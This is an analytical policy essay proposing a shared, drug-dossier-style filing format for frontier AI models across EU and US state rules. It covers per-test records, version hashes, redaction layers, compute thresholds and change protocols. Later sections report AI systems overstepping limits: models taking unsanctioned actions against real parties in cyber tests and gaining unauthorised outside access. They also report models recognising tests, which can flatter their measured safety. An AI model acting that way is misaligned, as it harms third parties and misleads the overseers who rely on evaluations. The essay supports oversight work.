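The common drug dossier puts local paperwork in a regional module and everything else in a fixed order. A frontier AI filing could follow the same pattern. The last column uses section numbers from the Illinois law. California and New York have most of the same items under other numbers.

| Module | Contents | EU items | Illinois items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regional | Ownership, contacts and audit report; for the EU, six-month plans and wider changes in risk | Form: legal name; Measures 7.3(4) and 7.5 | 18; 10(c)(1)(A)–(B); 10(d) |
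| 2. Summary | Conclusions under each law; reasons for release | Measures 7.2 and 10.2 | 10(c)(2) |
| 3. Model identity and security | Identifier, versions, design, training computation, protection of the weights | Form: identity, design and computation; Measures 7.1(1), 7.1(3) and 7.3(3) | 10(c)(1)(C)–(E) |
| 4. Evaluations | One record for each test; outside evaluators' reports | Measures 7.3(1) and 7.4 | Evidence for 10(c)(2)(A)–(C) |
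| 5. Safeguards and deployment | Intended behaviour, permitted uses, safeguards and their limits | Form: uses; Measures 7.1(4) and 7.3(2) | 10(c)(1)(F)–(G); 10(c)(2)(D) |
| 6. Internal use | How the company uses the model, and the resulting risks | Measure 7.1(2) | 10(e) |
| EU extension | Evidence on risks that only the EU covers | Measure 7.3(1), for those risks | None |

The framework would stay outside the modules because it describes how the company manages risk across all its models. Each filing would cite the version in force. The developer would keep details of training data and energy use until the AI Office asked for them, as it does now.

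Module 6 would also go to the state agencies on its own every three months. It could use the format that Delaney and colleagues designed for internal-use reports.

In Module 5, the developer would describe the rules it wants the model to follow, including the topics the model should refuse to help with. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking that the description is complete by comparing it with the developer's advertisements, framework and Model Report. For example, if a company advertised Model A as an autonomous research assistant but left autonomous research out of the description, a regulator could ask why.

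The EU extension would hold evidence on harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. If the developer tested how well Model A could persuade voters, the results would go there. The EU label would show state readers that the developer had not found a catastrophic risk under their laws. The extension would also cover any other systemic risk the developer identified only under the Code. A similar state extension could cover crimes a model commits autonomously, such as theft.

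Developers could adopt this layout without a change in the law. All three states accept a transparency report that forms part of a larger document, and the Code specifies the contents of a Model Report but not their order. The developer of Model A would still make fourteen filings in January 2028, but the number of different documents would fall from eight to six: one framework, one model dossier, one internal-use summary, two disclosure statements and one audit report. The last three would go in Module 1 but remain separate documents.

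### A record for each test

Module 4 needs the most detail, because a score alone can mislead anyone who didn't run the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model. Its reported scores on the MMLU benchmark were 63.7 and 48.8 because testers used different software to run the benchmark.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the reporting checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They expect the checklist to be fairly easy to extend from chemical and biological risks to areas such as cybersecurity.

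The following record is based mainly on that checklist and the EU Code. Every entry is invented.

| Field | Invented entry for Model A |
|---|---|
| Record | BIO-014, version 1; test finished 11 January 2027 |
| Model version | Weights 3, instructions 2 (A-w3-i2) |
| Threat | Helping an untrained person correct mistakes in dangerous laboratory work |
| Decision rule, set before the test | A score below 40% without safeguards rules out the capability |
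| Test and scoring | 200 short-answer questions; another AI model graded the answers and agreed with two experts on 94% of a sample |
| Tools and settings | Web search and code execution; up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer |
| Safeguards | Off in the main test (s0); version 5 on in a second test (s5) |
| Effort to draw out the capability | 15 staff-days of work on prompts; no fine-tuning |
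| Evaluators and access | Company team, with full access; an outside laboratory repeated 50 questions over 20 business days and could see the model's reasoning |
| Runs | Five per question |
| Result | Mean of 62% without safeguards and 4% with them |
| Uncertainty | 55% to 69% without safeguards, at 95% confidence |
| Human comparison | 12 specialists scored 51% on average |
| Known limits | Text only; no test of practical laboratory skill |

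The developer had set 40% as the score below which it would rule out the capability, and Model A scored 62%. The developer therefore can't claim that the model is too weak to help. It has to rely on the safeguards, which cut the score to 4%, and Module 5 must include evidence that they are hard to get around.

The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of questions. Model A gave 1,000 answers, five to each of 200 questions. If the developer treated them all as independent, the margin of error would be

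1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 3 percentage points.

But asking the same question five times reveals little about how the model would do on other questions. With the 200 questions as the sample, the margin is up to

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 7 percentage points.

A regulator who saw only "62%, plus or minus 3" would think the result more precise than it was.

The entry on effort shows another weakness. The EU Code requires developers to try at least as hard to draw out a capability as people who might misuse it would, and it mentions fine-tuning as one method. The developer of Model A did no fine-tuning, so the AI Office could reasonably ask whether 62% was too low. The state laws set no comparable standard, but a state agency with the same record could ask the same question.

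A complete record can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say their checklist assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or of the conclusions a company draws from it.

### Version numbers and the change log

A score is useful only if a regulator can tell which version of the model produced it. The EU form includes a unique model name, a version number for the document itself and, where available, evidence that the model is authentic. If a company distributes the model's files, this evidence can be a secure hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters a single weight. If the company runs the model as an online service, it can give a web address instead.

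A web address is much weaker evidence, because the company can replace the model without changing the address. A shared filing should require a hash in both cases, so an inspector could later check it against the company's stored files.

A model can also behave differently when its weights stay the same, for instance if the developer changes its standing instructions or safeguards. The identifier therefore needs separate numbers for the weights, instructions and safeguards. If the developer of Model A loosens a filter, version A-w3-i2-s5 becomes A-w3-i2-s6. The 62% result without safeguards remains valid, but the 4% result with safeguards needs a new test.

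One change log could serve the EU and the states. EU signatories must explain how and why they updated a framework or Model Report and give a version number and date. The states require developers to publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The log could also mark each change the way electronic drug dossiers do, so that software could assemble the current filing.

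Old records should stay in the archive. In the collection of test results that Batzner and colleagues run, contributors can't edit a record once it is accepted and must fix mistakes through a separate correction or retraction. The same rule would stop a developer from quietly improving an old score.

The EU Code requires developers to keep earlier versions of the model documentation for ten years after release. In Illinois, they must keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Keeping the whole archive for whichever period is longer would satisfy both rules.

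### Public and confidential layers

Under the state laws, developers may redact a framework or transparency report only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU Code, developers must give the AI Office the full Model Report, except anything national security law requires them to withhold.

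A shared filing could have one full text, with each item labeled by who may see it. Software would then produce the public version by replacing each confidential item with the reason for its removal. The states' grounds for redaction should govern this version, because the EU Code lets developers remove "sensitive commercial information" from their public summaries, a category that sounds broader than trade secrets.

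The EU form already gives different readers different amounts of detail about the same fact. The AI Office can see the training computation to two significant figures, national authorities can see its order of magnitude, and companies that build products on the model don't receive it.

Sending every regulator the confidential layer could expose it to public-records requests. The Illinois General Assembly exempted only incident reports, internal-use summaries, unredacted audit reports, audit papers and whistleblower reports from these requests. The list doesn't include a full test record that a developer submits voluntarily, although a more general exemption might protect parts of it. Unless the state extends the list, a cautious developer would send the full Module 4 to the AI Office and give Illinois the public version.

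Some details could help a reader build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, which would provide a statement for the report. The public would have to trust that body instead of relying on the company's word alone.

### What Illinois requires in machine-readable form

The Illinois rule on machine-readable text, Section 10(c)(3), applies to only four summaries in a large developer's transparency report: its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. The rule doesn't apply to basic facts in the same report, such as the release date, or to frameworks, internal-use summaries, incident reports or audits.

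The stated purpose is "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the Act neither defines "machine-readable" nor specifies a file format. A developer could argue that an ordinary web page qualifies, since software can read it. But a web page would do little for verification, because the software would still have to identify which number was the score and which version of the model achieved it.

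Bank regulators use fixed templates for figures and allow more freedom in text, and AI regulators could do the same. The developer of Model A would explain its reasoning in ordinary prose and tag the model version, state of the safeguards, score, uncertainty and whether a higher score is better. As Batzner and colleagues point out, a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test.

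Regulators could use existing tags. Batzner and colleagues store the results of each test run in JSON, a common text format for data, and provide software that converts results from three widely used testing programs to that format. By May 2026, their collection held more than 200,000 results.

The format in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is too lenient for a legal filing, however. It has few compulsory fields so that people can add old or incomplete results, and even the date of the test is optional. A regulator would have to make the date compulsory, along with most of the fields in Model A's record. Otherwise, a developer could support a new safety claim with an old test.

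### Who could maintain the format

Someone would have to settle disputes about the fields, publish new versions and withdraw old ones. There are four plausible candidates:

| Candidate | Mandate | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Enforces the EU rules; has no authority over US states | Skilled staff, but too few of them in 2025 | Independent of developers, but one of the four filing regimes |
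| International network of AI safety institutes | Agrees on testing methods; cannot bind regulators | Government specialists in AI testing | Public bodies, but US states have no seat |
| ISO, the international standards body | Publishes voluntary standards by consensus | Long experience of risk management, little of frontier AI | No single company or government controls the text |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | None from governments | Closest to the models and tests | Developers would design their own filings |

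The AI Office has the strongest legal position. Since August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It also has experience with forms for model documentation and serious incidents. But when the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the office had too few staff and nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even with enough staff, the office would have trouble persuading US states to let an EU regulator control their forms.

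The United Kingdom coordinates the international network, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. In July 2026 the network published guidance on automated tests of language models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the intended readers as outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Agreeing on the contents of an evaluation record, as Christoph proposed, would be a natural next step. The EU Code also gives the network a small formal role. Developers identifying risks must consider relevant information from initiatives such as the network if the AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for this purpose.

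ISO's main weakness is speed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) values the tested methods in ISO's risk management standards but notes that ISO reviews them only every five years and did not design them for frontier AI. METR (2025) had a free template for an EU framework ready within about five weeks of the final Code. An ISO standard would still have some legal weight in the United States, because all three state laws require developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks.

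An industry body could probably write a workable format fastest, since its members run the tests and already produce system cards. But they would also have a reason to leave out fields that make their models look dangerous.

Dividing the work is probably best. The network could maintain the evaluation record, where technical knowledge matters most. The AI Office and the three state agencies would have to maintain the other modules together, because their own laws determine the contents. Developers could propose changes and comment on drafts, but only the regulators would vote, as in the final adoption of drug guidelines. ISO could turn parts of the format into a formal standard once those parts stopped changing.

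## What does not carry over to fast-changing AI models

Drug and bank regulators designed their common formats for products that change slowly and companies that need permission to operate. Frontier models change quickly, and most of their developers' filings do not need approval. Some of the resulting problems have workable solutions, but a better format alone would solve few of them.

### A product that changes every few months

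A tablet's chemistry should stay the same from month to month, but a developer can change an AI model's weights, tools, standing instructions or safeguards overnight.

Developers also replace whole models often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and followed it with versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by late October 2026, about one every two months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, with at least GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in between. Google took longer to release a new generation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, and Gemini 4 was out by late October 2026.

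Reviews of new cancer drugs took a median of 200 days at the FDA and 426 in Europe. If reviewers had started work on Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, a 200-day review would have ended on 24 October, 16 days before Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2. A 426-day review would end on 7 June 2027.

That comparison is a little unfair, because a new version of a model may be more like a change to an existing drug. The FDA lets companies make some moderate manufacturing changes after 30 days' notice, a wait that would fit between most AI releases. But a chemist can usually predict how much a new mixing tank might affect a tablet, whereas it is hard to tell from a model's version number how much has changed. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the company's earlier capability trend,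 within the margin of error. According to the same post, Mythos Preview had made a much larger jump.

### How the EU Code handles updates

The European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter is more specific than the state laws about when a changed model needs a new report. A signatory must update its Model Report if something has materially undermined its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a much better testing method or a near miss involving a similar model could all do this. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version.

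Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. That deadline may rarely come due for a company that releases a stronger model every two months. Testing is the tighter constraint, since the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which is about half of a two-month interval. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, by which time the public could have been using the model for three weeks.

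The Code reduces the work for models it calls "similarly safe or safer". The developer compares the new model with a reference model that has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out. For each kind of risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
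- No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates but must still send a Model Report.

Suppose the developer of Model A releases a cheaper version that scores 55% without safeguards on the biology test from the earlier example, compared with Model A's 62%. If the cheaper version also meets the other conditions, it can qualify for the exemption for biological risk. A successor that scores 75% cannot, so the exemption helps with cheap variants but not with the releases that matter most. The exemption should also prevent small increases from adding up unnoticed, because on a strict reading a model that skipped part of the assessment cannot serve as the reference for a later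 one.

### What a change protocol could cover

A change protocol like those for drugs and AI medical devices would let a developer and the AI Office agree in advance which changes need no new assessment. The Code already provides part of this by requiring a Model Report to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold. However, the AI Office does not approve a list of permitted changes.

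A protocol for Model A might work for some changes and not others:

| Planned change | Test agreed in advance | Suitable for a protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter on biology questions | Score with safeguards stays at about 4% | Yes |
| Compressed weights that cost less to run | Every score stays within its earlier margin | Probably |
| Ten times more computation per answer | Repeat every test at the new limit | Only if the scores do not rise |
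| Control of laboratory equipment | None, because the existing test is text only | No |
| More training to improve general ability | None for abilities nobody has predicted | No |

Even the first change needs a larger test than the developer has. With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score of 4% is about

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 2.7 percentage points.

A rise to 6% could therefore be due to chance. Reducing the margin to one point would take nearly 1,500 questions.

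The third change can alter what a model is able to do, even though it may look like just a setting. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that running frontier models with much higher limits on computation changed both the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to move.

A protocol would suit maintenance, where the developer expects the model's abilities to stay the same, but would be of little use for upgrades, which are meant to add abilities.

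### No settled measure

Reviewers of a cancer drug can often look at how long patients lived. Frontier AI has no measure that developers and regulators accept as widely, and its tests can become obsolete within a year.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on whether the adapted run counts.

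Other tests can no longer measure the strongest models precisely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A regulator could not use that result to tell how much stronger the next model was.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it a good candidate to be one of several measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in response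 but warned that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two companies' figures are not comparable either, because each company uses its own text and units. Perplexity is calculated from a quantity called loss. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 500 on the same 1,000 characters, but one divides them into 250 pieces and the other into 200. The first model's loss per piece is 2.0 and the second's is 2.5, though both average 0.5 per character.

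A regulator could require every developer to test its models on the same text and report the results in the same unit, much as bank supervisors had 32 banks assess the same hypothetical borrowers. The figures would be comparable, but they would measure how well a model predicts text, and two models with the same figure could pose very different dangers after later training.

### Models that recognise tests

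Unlike a drug, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

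AISI later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

The explanation matters because awareness alone can improve a score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it does not. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is

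0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the rate falls to about 1.5%, even though the model behaves as before in situations it takes to be real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. A shared test record should therefore include how often the model appeared to recognise the test, a field missing from the record for Model A.

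### What METR could and could not confirm

In the August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason becomes less reassuring with each stronger model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

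Confidential examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in mid-July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. A common filing could show which threshold a developer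 used, but would not settle whether its model had crossed it.

### A computing threshold that loses its meaning

The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations assumes that the most capable models need the most computation, but that assumption is already weak. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes later training. A reply to that post notes that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that the Mythos and Fable models used more.

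A model below the threshold needs no state transparency report, however capable it is. The states would still require a framework from its developer if the developer had trained a larger model. Anthropic believes that outsiders have tended to overestimate how much computation it uses, so Epoch AI's estimate of three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 may be too high.

As training methods improve, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations will miss models as capable as those it catches today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below the threshold after about 15 months.

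A fixed compute threshold can miss excellent models, and one as low as the EU's can also cover mediocre ones. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face its duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier.

Computation still has one advantage as a trigger, which is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. It could remain a first screen if regulators could also add capable models below the threshold and exempt weaker ones above it, as the European Commission already can. Another option is to base duties on company size, as the federal FRONTIER Act would with its revenue and spending tests, but a small company with an efficient training method could escape those too.

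### Risk before release

A dossier sent at release comes too late for risks that arise while the developer tests or uses a model internally. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluators had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident, and the company found it only in August, so a dossier filed at the model's release could not have included it.

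机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts of three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. METR's review of automated research covered models from mid-July and came out 113 days later, on 5 November. By then, Anthropic already had the August and September models.

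Drug regulators handle risk before approval separately. A company that wants to try an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an application and normally wait 30 days. The quarterly internal-use summaries are the nearest counterpart in the state AI laws, but a developer can start using the model before it sends one.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that could make these summaries more informative: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Regular figures and outside access would reveal more about internal use than a longer report at release, if all developers measured the figures the same way.

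### Few companies to share the cost

A common AI filing would probably save few hours in total. The layout proposed earlier would spare Model A's developer two documents, or 30 across 15 such companies. By contrast, 347 new drugs won approval from both the FDA and the EMA between 2013 and 2023. If the common dossier saved two to six months of reformatting for each drug, as the industry estimated, it saved roughly 60 to 170 years of work in total.

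A small group of filers also makes comparisons harder. Bank supervisors can publish anonymous results for 32 banks and look for outliers. With five AI developers, readers might guess which company was which, and one unusual result would be hard to interpret.

A common format would save companies little on each filing, but a regulator with too few experts could find the same facts much faster. If 15 companies each released six models a year, the AI Office could receive 90 Model Reports. With 20 tests in each, its staff would have 1,800 test records to compare.

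### Disclosure without approval

A drug company has a strong reason to complete every part of its dossier, because the FDA can keep the drug off the market. Adopting a similar dossier for AI would not give a state agency the power to keep a model off the market.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether governments should approve frontier models as they do drugs. Under approval regulation, a company may sell its product only after experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government bases its licence at least partly on the results. They found four areas where this fits frontier AI poorly:

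- Regulators would have trouble defining the product.
- Nobody knows the probabilities of many possible harms, or even what all the harms are.
- Risks can spread from one user or system to others, whereas a drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it.
- Several companies may build, modify and deploy the same model, so responsibility is divided.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work. They argued that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and that better tests could overcome some of these difficulties. The FDA's authority also grew in stages. Under the 1938 drug law, an application generally took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. Congress did not require the FDA's positive approval and evidence that a drug worked until 1962.

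California may be moving in the same direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set its own baseline standards and require independent tests throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state power to order a shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. If these recommendations became law, filings in California would serve as evidence for government decisions, but they would also differ more from those in New York and Illinois.

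### Whether to agree on a format now

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers. Acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. A common filing raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

Those who would wait to standardize AI filings can point to the electronic drug dossier, whose 2008 version most regulators still use. A form can also influence the work it describes. If it has boxes for scores on written questions, developers may keep improving those tests while the danger shifts to agents that work unsupervised for days. Different evaluation methods, like competing accounting standards, let regulators see alternatives they would miss with only one.

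The reason to start now is that some information is hard to recover later. Readers can interpret GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 100% and 70.3% only because ARC Prize recorded the setup behind each. If a developer does not record a test's computing limit, tools and model version, a regulator may be unable to repeat the test after the company has withdrawn the model. Drug regulators worked on technical requirements for seven years before they took up a common dossier. A developer releasing a model every two months would bring out about 40 in that time.

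The two sides disagree less if the format covers how developers describe tests, not which tests they run. The drafting experts recommended reviewing the EU Code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years may suit headings and identifiers, but it may be too long for tests, since ARC-AGI-3 scores went from under 1% to 100% in eight months. Any required tests should expire after perhaps six months unless regulators renew them. Developers could add new tests at any time, using the same basic record, and regulators would keep the old results for comparison.
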